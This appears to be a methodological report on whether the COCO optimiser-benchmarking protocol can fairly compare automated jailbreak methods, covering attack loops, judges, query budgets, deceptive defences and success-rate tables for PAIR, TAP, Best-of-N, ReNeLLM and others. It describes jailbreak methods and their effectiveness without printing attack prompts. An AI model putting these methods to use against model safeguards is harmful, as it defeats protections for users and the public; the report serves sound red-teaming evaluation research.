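# Can the COCO benchmarking protocol compare automated red-teaming methods?

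## Automated red-teaming as a search problem

Automated red-teaming uses software to search for inputs that make an AI system do what its developers trained it not to do. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware, and a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway is a *jailbreak*. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a jailbreak, in which the user works against the intentions of the model's designer, from a *prompt injection*, in which an outsider works against the user, for instance by getting an AI assistant to send private data elsewhere.

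Companies red-team their models before release to find and fix problems. They have relied on people to do this by hand, but *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues for automating it because manual testing cannot cover the range of situations a model might meet. Dozens of automated methods now exist, and it is hard to tell which are better. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies, argues that a success rate does not depend on the attack method alone. Papers test the same named attack with different query budgets, helper models and rules for what counts as success.

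Numerical optimisation has a well-developed method for a similar problem, comparing optimisers. An optimiser is an algorithm that searches for the input that minimises a function, and in the black-box setting it can only submit inputs and observe the function's values. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard platform for comparing black-box optimisers. The platform runs each optimiser on many randomised test problems, sets quality levels in advance, and counts how many function evaluations the optimiser needs to reach each level. This is *fixed-target measurement*, and COCO's designers prefer it to *fixed-budget measurement*, which gives every algorithm the same number of evaluations and compares the quality reached. Red-teaming papers tend to report the success rate at the end of a run, often without giving each method the same budget.

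Like a black-box optimiser, an automated attack submits inputs to a system whose internals it cannot see and learns from the responses, so COCO's protocol seems transferable to red-teaming. Whether it is depends on how closely the parts of an attack correspond to the parts of an optimisation run.

### The attack loop

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the attacker's task in one line. Let G be a harmful goal and LLM(P) the model's response to a prompt P. The attacker must

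find P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True,

where P may be any sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), of any length. The goal G is the *harmful request*, the thing a well-behaved model should refuse. The model under attack is the *target model*. The *judge* is whatever decides that a response counts as a success for the attacker: a person, a rule that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in a second survey titled *SoK*, add a detail that is easy to miss. Their judge compares the response with the original request and never sees the jailbreak prompt, because the attack may have changed the wording so much that the intent no longer shows in it.

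Most methods repeat a loop of proposing a prompt, reading the response, scoring it and revising the prompt. Nasr and colleagues find a similar four-step loop in most adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed or tuned for the defence they face. They count human red-teaming as another way of running the loop.

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, describe the loop in more detail. In each cycle, the attack method creates N prompts from a stock of templates and sends them to the defended model. The attacker's own judge scores every response, and prompts whose responses score above a threshold go into a candidate set. The attacker may then check up to K candidates by hand, with K usually small because checking takes time, and the method updates its templates before the next cycle. The judge is very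 important to this process because it selects the few responses that a person will look at and its scores guide the next round of prompts.

### What the methods spend

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sorts black-box attacks, which have access only to the model's inputs and outputs, by the resources they consume. This is the useful way to sort attack methods when comparing how much they use.

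The simplest of these methods inserts the harmful request into each of a fixed set of human-written templates and sends the results to the target model. The three sets that He and colleagues test hold five or eight templates each, and a larger budget doesn't help once the method has used them all. Methods like this are search only in a loose sense. Ten of the 34 attacks that Xu and colleagues tabulate need no feedback from the target model.

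Repeated random variation takes more calls but still doesn't use a second model. Best-of-N, the usual example, samples random variants of a prompt until one works or the budget runs out, so its success rate rises with the number of attempts.

Other methods use a second language model, the *attacker model*, to revise prompts. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attacker model repeatedly rewrites its prompt based on the target model's responses. TAP arranges a similar search as a tree with several branches. Running these methods takes both *target calls* and *attacker calls*, where a call is one response generated by the model in question. He and colleagues count every separately generated response as a target call, even when one batched request returns several. A method can reduce its target calls by making more attacker calls on each prompt before sending it, so both counts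 are needed to measure how much computation a method uses.

Gradient-based search needs the target model's weights. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adjusts a short string of tokens to make a compliant reply more probable. It takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues give its usual settings as 500 steps with 512 queries per step, or 256,000 queries for a string of only 20 tokens. Mazeika and colleagues report that a single test case against a fairly small model takes about 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor.

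An attacker may have full access to the model's weights, see only text, or see text along with the probabilities that the model assigns to possible tokens. The comparison with COCO is cleanest when the attacker sees only text. This is also the common case, since only six of the 34 attacks in Xu and colleagues' table require full access to the weights.

### What the 2024 benchmarks fixed

The headline number in nearly all of this work is the *attack success rate* (ASR). Mazeika and colleagues define it for one harmful behaviour y. The attack method hands over N finished test cases, the target model generates a response r to each, and a classifier c returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

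ASR = (1/N) × [c(r₁, y) + c(r₂, y) + … + c(r_N, y)].

This formula doesn't account for how many prompts the method tried to find its N test cases, so a method that found them in ten calls gets the same score as one that needed a hundred thousand. He et al. include this budget in their metric, ASR@b, which is the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds within b calls to the target.

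HarmBench addressed a different source of confusion, the lack of a standard evaluation. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, with little overlap between them. Those papers had not standardised the number of tokens that the target model generated before scoring, and this alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench set the number at 512 and supplied 510 harmful behaviours (400 text and 110 with images), along with trained classifiers to act as judges. Its first release compared 18 attack methods on 33 models.

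JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. The harmless ones are used to detect models that refuse too much. Chao and colleagues chose its judge by comparing six candidates with the majority vote of three human experts.

Neither benchmark equalised the search budget. HarmBench ran most methods from their original code, and JailbreakBench places no constraint on an attack's settings. JailbreakBench does report the average number of queries, which is an improvement because success rates don't reflect how much searching an attack did. On Vicuna, an open-weight model, GCG succeeded on 80% of the behaviours with an average of 256,000 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 69% with an average of 34. Which attack is better depends on the resources each query takes, and the two counts are not quite in the same unit because most of GCG's queries compute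 a probability without generating a response.

In the same results, an attack that combines a hand-tuned template with random search needed only two queries on average against Vicuna. Chao and colleagues note that this figure excludes the queries spent beforehand on optimising the template and its starting string. COCO partly guards against such preparation by moving the location of the best solution from one instance of a function to the next, so a memorised solution will not carry over. It is not obvious how to do the same for prompts.

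### What corresponds to what

The table sets COCO's terms, as Hansen and colleagues define them, beside their nearest equivalents in red-teaming.

| In COCO | In automated red-teaming | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Attack method | Some attack methods use no feedback |
| Function | Target model together with one harmful request | COCO's functions are public; the weights of many commercial models are not |
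| Point in the search space | Prompt | A point is a list of n numbers; a prompt is text of any length |
| Function value | Judge's verdict on the response | The verdict is often only yes or no |
| Evaluation | Target call | An attack may also spend attacker calls and judge calls |
| Target value | The verdict or score that counts as success | COCO can set about 100 levels per instance; a yes-or-no judge allows one |
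| Runtime | Target calls up to the first success | A failed run gives only a lower bound, in both fields |
| Instance | No settled counterpart | Harmful requests and random strings are both candidates |

The gap that seems most serious to me is the one behind "function value".

In this row, the table makes COCO and red-teaming look more alike than they are. An optimiser in COCO reads the same number that COCO uses to assess it, whereas an attack method gets back text and has to score it with its own judge. To prevent overfitting, HarmBench forbids methods from optimising against its test classifier, and JailbreakBench bars submissions from using its judge. The rule is sensible, but it means that the attack method optimises a different function from the one the benchmark uses for scoring.

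The word "target" is also ambiguous. In COCO it means a level of solution quality that the optimiser must reach, whereas in red-teaming it usually means the model under attack. Some red-teaming work also uses it for the compliant opening phrase that GCG is designed to make more probable, and JailbreakBench's dataset has a "Target" field that holds such a phrase. It is safest to write *target model* for the system and *target value* for the level of quality, and to avoid "target" alone when discussing both.

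### Three senses of "adversarial"

One objection to the comparison is that a defended model resists attack, whereas COCO's functions do not resist optimization. The objection has some merit, but "resistance" covers three situations that affect measurement quite differently.

COCO can treat a hardened target model as a difficult function if the model's defence doesn't change between calls. Developers may have trained the model against known attacks or put a filter in front of it, but *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) notes that a defence typically retains nothing from the attacks it has blocked or let through. HarmBench and JailbreakBench also remove the randomness by making the model choose its most probable token at every step. However, Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence has passed a convincing test only when it has faced attacks adapted to it, and a method that researchers rebuild for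 each defence is no longer the single fixed algorithm that COCO compares.

A target model may also give false feedback. Ordinary refusals are predictable, so the attacker's judge can recognise failures and guide the search accurately. Soosahabi and Namsani study a defence that answers a detected attack with a reply that looks like a success but contains nothing usable, and *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a similar scheme. The underlying function need not change under such a defence. In Soosahabi and Namsani's analysis, the model's chance of producing a harmful response stays constant throughout an attack cycle. But the attacker misreads the replies and may stop early on a worthless one. Runtime can then mean either the number of calls until the attacker's judge reports a success or the number until a real success occurs, if one ever does.

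Finally, a *responsive target* is a target model or defence that may change because of the queries it receives. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) presents a defence that learns during an iterative attack. The fiftieth prompt is then tested on a different system from the first, partly because of the prompts in between, so there is no longer a single function to evaluate. Researchers also cannot run a second attack method afterwards and compare the counts unless they first reset the defence.

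A single system could combine these properties, but they challenge separate assumptions of COCO's protocol: that the algorithm is fixed, that feedback is truthful, and that the function does not change. Other assumptions are in doubt even when the target model is entirely passive: that one evaluation is a fair unit of cost, that instances of a problem are equivalent, and that everyone measures success in the same way. The report first describes the protocol, then uses eight cases from the red-teaming literature to test these assumptions in turn, beginning with cost.

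## How COCO compares optimisers

COCO's main test suite, bbob (black-box optimisation benchmarking), contains 24 functions. Each takes a list of numbers, whose length is the function's *dimension*, and returns a single number. The functions are noiseless, so the same input always returns the same value. *COCO BBOB*, a documentation page for MetaBox, another benchmarking package, lists six dimensions (2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 40) and 15 instances of each function per dimension, which makes 24 × 6 × 15 = 2,160 problems. COCO's archive holds results for more than 250 algorithms on this suite.

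### How COCO makes an instance

Finck, Hansen and colleagues (2009), in *Function definitions*, give the formulas. The simplest is the sphere function,

f(x) = ‖x − x_opt‖² + f_opt,

where x_opt is the best point, f_opt is the value there, and the first term is the squared distance from the best point to the point x that the optimiser has tried. Other functions are much harder. One has a long bent valley that the search must follow, another has plateaus where small steps change nothing, and a third has roughly 10^D local optima in D dimensions. Some come in pairs, so that a difference in results has a clear cause. Function 10, for example, is a rotated version of function 2. An optimiser that does well on function 2 and badly on function 10 was probably solving for one coordinate at a time, which stops working once the rotation has mixed the coordinates.

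The search domain runs from −5 to 5 in every coordinate. To make an instance, COCO usually picks x_opt at random, with each coordinate between −4 and 4, and adds a random constant f_opt to all the values. It also applies random rotations to most of the functions, but not to the sphere, which looks the same from every direction. One instance of the two-dimensional sphere might have its best point at (2.1, −3.4) with a value of 37.62, and another at (−0.8, 1.9) with a value of −12.05.

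Hansen and colleagues give two reasons for testing optimisers on several instances of each function. Instances provide repetitions, even for a deterministic optimiser, which would otherwise produce the same run every time. They also average away features of a function that shouldn't matter, such as the absolute location of its best point, so that no algorithm can profit from them, on purpose or by accident. Hansen and colleagues add that nobody knows which regularities are common in real-world problems, so deciding which features of a function count as irrelevant is a judgement call.

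### Optimisers that exploit a centred optimum

Many classic test functions have their best point where every coordinate is zero, which is also the centre of the usual search box. An optimiser that drifts towards the centre regardless of the function will look excellent on them. In *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (2023), Kůdela tests for this bias by running an optimiser on 13 classic functions, then on shifted versions of them, and dividing the second error by the first. The ratio should be close to 1 for an optimiser without a centre bias.

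The ratio is far above 1 for many published optimisers. In *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes*, Xu, Zhong and Yu (2026) applied the test to 330 human-designed optimisers from two software libraries. They shifted each function by 10% of its range and flagged an optimiser if its average ratio exceeded 10. In five dimensions, they flagged 149 of the 325 that gave a valid result (45.8%), with a median ratio of about 7,000 among those flagged. Only 6 of 312 optimisers written by language models failed the same test. This isn't a fair comparison of human and machine design, because most of the machine-written programs had won a search that selected for benchmark scores, while the human-designed ones were library defaults.

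An optimiser's rank can depend heavily on the test problems. In *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026), an optimiser called HHO ranked first on centred functions in 30 dimensions but last on the same functions after they were shifted and rotated. It also finished in the lower half on three engineering problems.

Xu, Zhong and Yu also ran a controlled experiment on the source of such biases. A language model wrote and revised optimisers in 40 runs. Half of the runs scored candidates on centred functions, and half on functions with a fresh random shift each time. In ten dimensions, 5 of the 20 final optimisers from centred training were biased, compared with none of the 20 from shifted training. The p-value is 0.094 after correction for multiple tests, so this difference is weak evidence by itself. The history of the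 runs is more suggestive. Biased code reached the top of the population in six centred runs and three shifted ones, and it survived to the end in five of those six centred runs and none of the shifted ones.

COCO's own protection is incomplete, because the formulas for functions 9 and 19 contain a random rotation but no random shift. The formulas imply that the best point's distance from the centre of the box is always exactly one tenth of a corner's, and only its direction changes between instances. Xu, Zhong and Yu cite an earlier case in which a machine-written optimiser exploited this by sampling near the centre, and the researchers had to exclude those instances.

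Placing the optimum at the centre of the search space may help even an optimiser that isn't biased towards the centre. *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance* (2024) tested variants of CMA-ES, a widely used optimiser that samples points from a bell-shaped distribution and keeps adjusting its shape. On blends of two COCO functions, the variants did best when the optimum was at the centre, whichever kind of bias they had.

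### Why COCO fixes the target value

COCO prescribes no evaluation budget, so optimisers can run for different numbers of evaluations. Because it records the whole run, a researcher could take either a fixed-budget or a fixed-target measurement.

On a graph of the best value found so far against the number of evaluations, a fixed budget is a vertical line and a fixed target value is a horizontal line. The point where an algorithm's curve meets the horizontal line gives its runtime. Hansen and colleagues prefer fixed targets because runtime means the same thing on every function. If algorithm A has found a value half as large as algorithm B's, we can't generally tell how much harder the smaller value was to find. It might take three more evaluations on one function and a million on another. On any function, if A reaches the same value as B in half as many evaluations, it is twice as fast.

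The scale of a function's values is arbitrary. COCO's usual final target value is f_opt + 10⁻⁸, and Finck and colleagues point out that such a value is not intrinsically "very good", since it mainly reflects a multiplier in the function's definition. Multiplying a function by 1,000 makes every difference between its values 1,000 times larger. An optimiser that only checks which of two points is better still takes the same steps, so its runtimes stay the same as long as the target values are also multiplied by 1,000.

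Neither a fixed budget nor a fixed target always gives a usable number. Several optimisers may solve the problem early and tie if the budget is generous, and an optimiser may never reach a hard target value. COCO uses fixed targets and has a procedure for handling runs that miss them.

The argument for runtime also depends on evaluations taking up most of the computing time. COCO's protocol includes a separate experiment in which researchers time their algorithms, and Hansen and colleagues say that runtimes can usually be adjusted afterwards if an algorithm's internal computation takes up most of the time instead.

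### Where budgets still come in

In COCO's experimental procedure, Hansen and colleagues allow any evaluation budget for a run, but note that algorithms are comparable only up to the smallest budget given to any of them. They suggest starting with a small budget and repeating the experiment with larger ones, such as 3, 10, 30 and 100 evaluations per dimension.

COCO can also use budgets to choose the target values, which it does for problems where evaluations take so many resources that an optimiser can make only a few. It uses a reference algorithm, in practice an artificial one assembled from the best results at a 2009 workshop, and reference budgets of 0.5n, 1.2n, 3n, 10n and 50n evaluations, where n is the dimension. For each budget, COCO selects the easiest target value for which the reference algorithm needs more evaluations than that budget on average. In ten dimensions the 3n budget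 is 30 evaluations, so an optimiser that reaches the matching target value within 30 evaluations has beaten the reference algorithm on that problem.

The measurement is still a runtime to a fixed target value, and the budgets are used only to choose the target values. Hansen and colleagues like this method because choosing a sensible budget is easier than choosing a sensible function value, which requires some knowledge of the function. However, the target values then depend on which algorithms are in the reference data. The later journal version, *Anytime Performance Assessment in Blackbox Optimization Benchmarking*, uses the clearer name "budget-based targets".

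A single long run is misleading for algorithms that change their behaviour according to the budget. *Anytime Benchmarking of Budget-Dependent Algorithms with the COCO Platform* (Tušar, Hansen and Brockhoff, 2017) gives the example of methods that save some evaluations for the end of the run. The first 1,000 evaluations of a 100,000-evaluation run don't show how such a method would perform with a budget of 1,000.

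To assess an algorithm whose settings depend on its budget, Tušar and colleagues run it afresh with a series of growing budgets and join the pieces, using each run only for the stretch beyond the previous budget. Doing this for every budget from 1 to 1,000 would take 500,500 evaluations. With ten budgets for each factor of ten, it takes at most 4,859. They tried the approach on a version of differential evolution, an optimiser that works with a population of candidate points, and made the population larger for larger budgets. On ten-dimensional problems, the versions set up for small budgets improved faster at the start.

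### From one run to an anytime profile

A single run gives COCO one runtime for every target value that the optimiser reaches. Each target value equals f_opt plus a *precision*. The precisions are commonly 51 values from 100 down to 10⁻⁸, each about 1.6 times smaller than the last. On the instance above, where f_opt = 37.62, a run might get within 100 of f_opt after 4 evaluations, within 1 after 90 and within 10⁻⁸ after 800.

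COCO then pools the runtimes from many instances and target values, and often from many functions. Each combination of function, instance and target value counts as one problem, and COCO plots the share of problems the optimiser has solved against the number of evaluations. This curve is an empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF), also known in optimisation as a data profile and called the *anytime profile* in this report. Unsolved problems have no runtime but still count towards the total, so if an optimiser never solves 30% of the problems, its curve levels off at 70%.

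Hansen and colleagues illustrate the profile with pure random search on 15 instances of the five-dimensional sphere. The search solves almost 20% of the problems within 5,000 evaluations. Readers can also use the profile to find the budget needed to solve a given share of the problems. COCO plots evaluations on a logarithmic axis, so a constant horizontal gap between two curves means that one optimiser is faster by a constant factor.

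The whole curve is more useful than a result at a single number of evaluations, because the better of two algorithms can change as evaluations increase. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) compares CMA-ES with BFGS, a classic method that estimates the function's curvature as it runs. On function 14 in ten dimensions, BFGS was ahead from about 50 to about 3,200 evaluations, and CMA-ES was ahead after that.

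COCO never pools results across dimensions. A user knows a problem's dimension in advance and can pick an algorithm to suit it, so averaging over dimensions would hide information the user could act on. By the same reasoning, Hansen and colleagues say that pooling makes sense for problems that a user cannot easily tell apart beforehand and is about equally likely to meet.

### Failed runs, simulated restarts and ART

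An optimiser that always succeeds but is slow is hard to compare with one that sometimes succeeds quickly and otherwise fails. COCO compares them by estimating how long each would take to succeed if a user restarted it after every failure. It simulates these restarts from the existing runs.

For one function, dimension and precision, COCO has about 15 runs, one per instance. It draws runs at random, with replacement, until it draws one that succeeded. The simulated runtime is that run's runtime plus all the evaluations used by the failed runs drawn before it. COCO repeats this a hundred or even a thousand times and builds the anytime profile from the simulated runtimes.

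The *average runtime* (ART, written aRT by COCO and ERT in older papers) estimates the mean of this process directly:

ART = (evaluations in successful runs + evaluations in failed runs) / number of successful runs.

A successful run counts only up to the moment when it reached the target value. The formula follows from the expected runtime of a restarted algorithm. If p is the probability that a run succeeds, a user can expect (1 − p)/p failures before the first success, so

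expected runtime = mean length of a success + ((1 − p)/p) × mean length of a failure.

Replacing p with the observed share of successes gives the ART formula.

Suppose that an optimiser makes 15 runs, one on each instance. Ten succeed, after 120, 150, 180, 200, 240, 260, 300, 350, 400 and 500 evaluations. The other five give up after 1,000 evaluations each. The successes used 2,700 evaluations and the failures 5,000, so

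ART = (2,700 + 5,000) / 10 = 770.

The longer formula gives the same result. Successful runs took 270 evaluations on average, and there was half a failure per success, which gives 270 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 770 evaluations.

Averaging only the successes would be misleading. A second optimiser might succeed on 4 of the 15 instances, after 50 evaluations each time, and give up after 1,000 on each of the other 11. Judged on its successes alone, it would look more than five times as fast as the first optimiser, but its ART would be (200 + 11,000) / 4 = 2,800, more than three times the first optimiser's.

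Simulated restarts also extend the profile past the end of the real runs. The first optimiser has solved 7 of its 15 instances after 300 evaluations and 10, or 67%, after 1,000. If COCO draws two failed runs of 1,000 evaluations each and then the run that succeeded after 240, the simulated runtime is 2,240 evaluations, longer than any real run. The profile reaches 89% after 2,000 evaluations, because two thirds of the simulated runs succeed on the first draw and another two ninths on the second.

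ART depends on when an optimiser stops its failed runs. If the five failed runs had stopped after 500 evaluations, the same ten runs would still have succeeded, but ART would have dropped from 770 to 520. Hansen and colleagues consider it reasonable to count this as an advantage, since knowing when to stop is part of using an algorithm well. That view is harder to defend when the experimenter imposed the limit. They warn that simulated runtimes may then not reflect real performance, and that if fewer than half of the runs succeed, results at or beyond the limit are likely to be too pessimistic.

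They also warn about small numbers of successes. With 15 runs each, 4 successes against 0 is not a significant difference at the 5% level. (A two-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.10, and 5 successes against 0 would bring it below 0.05.) Yet the reported results can look very different. The second optimiser above has an ART of 2,800, while one with no successes has no ART, because the formula would divide by zero.

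A third warning is that one very hard instance can dominate the average runtime (ART) if the runtimes have a heavy tail, meaning that a few are far longer than the rest. COCO therefore does not average runtimes over different functions or target values, though Hansen and colleagues would allow averaging the logarithms of the runtimes.

### What the method assumes

These calculations rest on several assumptions. Hansen and colleagues spell out most of them, and the others follow from the way COCO works.

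- Instances of the same function have the same distribution of runtimes for a given precision. Only then can a run on one instance stand in for a restart on another.
- Restarts are independent, so a failed attempt makes the next one neither easier nor harder. This may not hold for a defence that learns from the attacks it receives.
- Every run has some chance of success. If the chance is zero, restarting never helps and the expected runtime is infinite.
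- The function doesn't change, either during a run or between one algorithm's runs and another's. COCO's functions are formulas, so it hardly needs to say so.
- An algorithm's performance after a given number of evaluations doesn't depend on its total budget, unless researchers use a correction like the one by Tušar and colleagues.
- One algorithm, with one setting, faces all the functions.

COCO's experimental procedure explicitly requires the same parameter setting on every function, and since 2012 it has prohibited settings chosen for particular functions. An algorithm may adapt to the dimension, because COCO provides it, but may not use the function's identity or known characteristics. Researchers who tune an algorithm to the suite should report roughly how many settings they tried and how many evaluations that took. They may enter several settings as separate algorithms if each runs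 on the entire suite.

The rule still allows an algorithm to change its own parameters during a run based on the results so far, as long as it doesn't start with information about which function it is optimising. COCO encourages restart strategies that adapt in this way, for instance by enlarging the population at each restart.

The worked example depends most on the assumption about instances. The 89% figure is right only if the first optimiser failed on five instances through bad luck. If it cannot solve those five, the true share stays at 67% however often a user restarts it, and the ART of 770 does not apply to a third of the instances, because the optimiser will never succeed on them. One run on each of the fifteen instances is not enough to distinguish the two cases. Bad luck is a plausible explanation when the instances are shifted copies of one function, but less plausible when they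 are harmful requests, some of which may be much harder than others.

### Are the instances really alike?

In *BBOB Instance Analysis*, Long, Vermetten and colleagues (2022) examined 500 instances of each function. They first compared the instances without running any optimiser. They evaluated 100 sets of 1,000 sample points on every instance and computed 65 numerical features of the landscape, such as its curvature and the distribution of its values. They then tested all 124,750 pairs of instances of each function for differences in each feature.

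Many features differed, even on the sphere. Moving the sphere doesn't change its shape, but it does change which part of it lies inside the box the samples come from. COCO defines most of its functions without hard boundaries, though many researchers treat the edges of the domain as strict limits. The differences were smaller in 20 dimensions than in five, and a few functions had none.

Long and colleagues then ran eight optimisers 50 times on each five-dimensional instance, 4.8 million runs in all. Only random search performed nearly the same across instances. The optimiser SPSA gave different results even on different instances of the sphere function, which fits earlier findings that it has a structural bias. More surprisingly, differential evolution and a variant of CMA-ES also differed between instances on some functions, such as function 12, a narrow curved ridge, although both should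 be largely unaffected by shifts and rotations. Long and colleagues suggest that boundaries and starting points are responsible. Shifting the function changes where an optimiser starts relative to the best point, which can greatly affect results near a boundary.

This is evidence against the strict assumption that instances have identical runtime distributions, but it doesn't show that COCO's comparisons are badly wrong. Long and colleagues didn't test runtimes directly. They used fixed-budget measurement, comparing the values reached after 1,000 and 10,000 evaluations. They also counted how often a difference was detectable, and with 50 runs per instance a detectable difference could still be small. They found no sign that the first five instances, which many studies use on their own, are less representative than any other five. Hansen and colleagues say that simulated restarts remain a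 reasonable measure when instances differ, but that the interpretation of the result is less meaningful.

Long and colleagues also found that, across the suite as a whole, points near the centre of the domain tend to have better values than points near the edge when averaged over instances. An optimiser that starts in the centre therefore has an advantage. Random shifts hide the exact location of the best point, but they don't make every part of the domain equally promising.

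Adding instances cannot fix a narrow choice of functions either. In *A Complementarity Analysis of the COCO Benchmark Problems and Artificially Generated Problems*, Škvorc, Eftimov and Korošec (2021) used similar landscape features to compare the 24 functions with 500 program-generated ones. They concluded that COCO's functions represent only a small subset of possible problems. The functions could still cover the known types of difficulty, which is the usual argument for benchmarking on COCO.

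### A profile without preset target values

COCO's anytime profile depends on which target values its designers picked. If neighbouring precisions are 10 and 1, a run that ends at 9 and a run that ends at 1.1 get the same credit. López-Ibáñez and colleagues propose the *empirical attainment function* (EAF) as an alternative. For any number of evaluations t and any function value z, it is

EAF(t, z) = share of runs that have found a value of z or better within t evaluations.

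Averaging the EAF over a list of target values gives exactly COCO's profile before any simulated restarts. As the list gets denser, the profile approaches the area under the EAF across the whole range of values, so COCO's profile approximates a curve that can be computed without choosing targets. López-Ibáñez and colleagues also prove that the area under the EAF equals the average area over the convergence curves of the individual runs. A researcher who wants only a single score for anytime performance can therefore compute the area over each run's curve and average the results.

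To see whether the approximation matters, they ranked 211 algorithms from COCO's archive by both methods. They added up the differences in rank and halved the sum, since every swap moves two algorithms. With 51 target values in ten dimensions, the halved total was 65, an average shift of about 0.6 places per algorithm. This is small, but it could change the result of a close comparison. The total was 163 with only five target values and 49 with 25, so adding target values didn't always bring the ranking closer to the EAF ranking.

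The EAF is easiest to justify when nobody knows which target values would be sensible. It also keeps more detail, such as the median run and the worst run at every point. It takes more computing and storage, but the extra load seems manageable. López-Ibáñez and colleagues processed 1,295 data sets in 432 seconds on one processor after thinning each to 50 points in time. Turning the EAF into a profile still requires choosing a range and a scale for the function values, and they took both from COCO. They also left out simulated restarts, so their profiles show only what happened within the actual runs.

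With a single target value, the EAF and COCO's profile without restarts are the same curve, so the EAF would add information to a comparison of red-teaming methods only if the judge gave graded scores instead of a yes or no.

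## Eleven jailbreak methods given the same number of calls

With a yes-or-no judge, an attack has only one target value to reach, so each harmful request has a single runtime, the number of calls to the target model until the judge first reports a success. He et al. measured these runtimes for 11 black-box attack methods, allowing each at most 100 calls per request. They call the protocol Fair-ASR.

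Three of the methods (CodeAttack, CipherChat and DeepInception) use fixed templates, and Best-of-N uses random variation. The other seven (PAIR, TAP, ReNeLLM, AutoDAN, AutoDAN-Turbo, GPTFuzzer and Rainbow Teaming) use an attacker model.

He and colleagues took 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. They attacked five models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss in two sizes (20 and 120 billion) and GPT-4o. All five ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token. The judge was Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta.

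All seven model-driven methods used the same small attacker model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that none had the advantage of a stronger one. He and colleagues then repeated the runs with Mistral-7B, a model of similar size. On HarmBench, the switch changed six methods' average success rates by at most 5.1 percentage points each, but AutoDAN's rose from 27.7% to 49.0%, so its results are specific to the attacker model used.

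### What counts as a call

Fair-ASR counts refusals, responses blocked by a filter and failed generations as target calls. It also counts exploration, so the warm-up rounds in which AutoDAN-Turbo tries out strategies use up part of its 100 calls. This is stricter than JailbreakBench's query counts, which left out the queries used to prepare a template. But Fair-ASR still does not count the human work of writing templates, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

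They record attacker calls separately and don't count them toward the budget. They budget target calls mainly because every black-box attack has to make them, whereas only some attacks use an attacker model. Target calls are also easy to count, even when the developer discloses nothing about the target model's computation. And they are scarce, because providers limit request rates and may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful requests.

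### The ASR-budget curve is a runtime profile

Let T be the runtime for a request, and n the number of requests. The attack success rate at budget b is

ASR@b = (number of requests with T ≤ b) / n.

Requests the method never breaks still count in n, so this is COCO's anytime profile with a single target value and no simulated restarts. Hansen and colleagues note that single-target profiles are already common in optimisation.

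Fair-ASR's second measure is *average target calls* (ATC), the mean number of calls that a method uses per request. A success counts up to the call on which it happened, and a failure counts as the full 100:

ATC = average of min(T, 100).

ATC is also the area above the curve. After b calls, a share 1 − ASR@b of the requests is still unbroken, and each of those uses one more call, so adding up these shares from b = 0 to b = 99 gives ATC.

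COCO objects to fixed-budget measurement because a difference in function values has no general meaning, but this objection doesn't apply to the share of requests a method breaks. If one method breaks 80 of 100 requests within 20 calls and another breaks 40 of the same 100, the first has broken twice as many, and rescaling the judge's internal scores and threshold together would not change that. The two shares don't show how much more searching the second method would have needed to break another 40 requests.

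Fair-ASR is closer to COCO than its emphasis on budgets suggests. The judge's threshold sets the target value and the data are runtimes, so the choice of budget only determines which point on the curve to read.

He and colleagues also report a measure that COCO's objection does apply to. For each request, a language model scores the first successful response, or the last response if none succeeded, from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it is. They then average these scores over the requests at a fixed budget. In a later experiment with 20 calls against three newer models, TAP and ReNeLLM succeeded on almost the same share of requests (35.0% and 35.3%), but their average scores were 0.427 and 0.329. TAP's successes may have been more detailed, or its failures may have ended in half-compliant answers. Either way, it's hard to say how many calls a difference of 0.1 corresponds to.

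A different weakness of ASR@b is that it stops separating methods near 100%. Hansen and colleagues want a performance measure to vary widely, and give values between 0.98 and 1.0 as an example of what to avoid. ReNeLLM's ASR@100 on HarmBench is between 97.0% and 99.5% for all five target models. Its ATC is more informative, at 2.5 calls for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.1 for the larger gpt-oss.

### How the ranking changes with the budget

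On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP breaks 60.5% of the HarmBench requests within 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. At 100 calls, Best-of-N is ahead, with 96.0% compared with 91.5% for TAP. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the number of calls at which a paper compares them.

The same thing happens on JailbreakBench. The table gives ASR@b in per cent, averaged over the five target models, for five of the methods.

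| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 83.8 | 36.4 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 92.4 | 45.2 | 38.4 | 33.4 | 36.8 |
| 30 | 97.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 43.0 |
| 50 | 98.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 65.4 | 47.8 |
| 100 | 99.4 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 54.4 |

ReNeLLM ranks first at every budget, so some comparisons don't depend on the call limit. PAIR's rank changes the most. Among the eight methods that can use all 100 calls, it is last after one call, third after five and sixth after 100.

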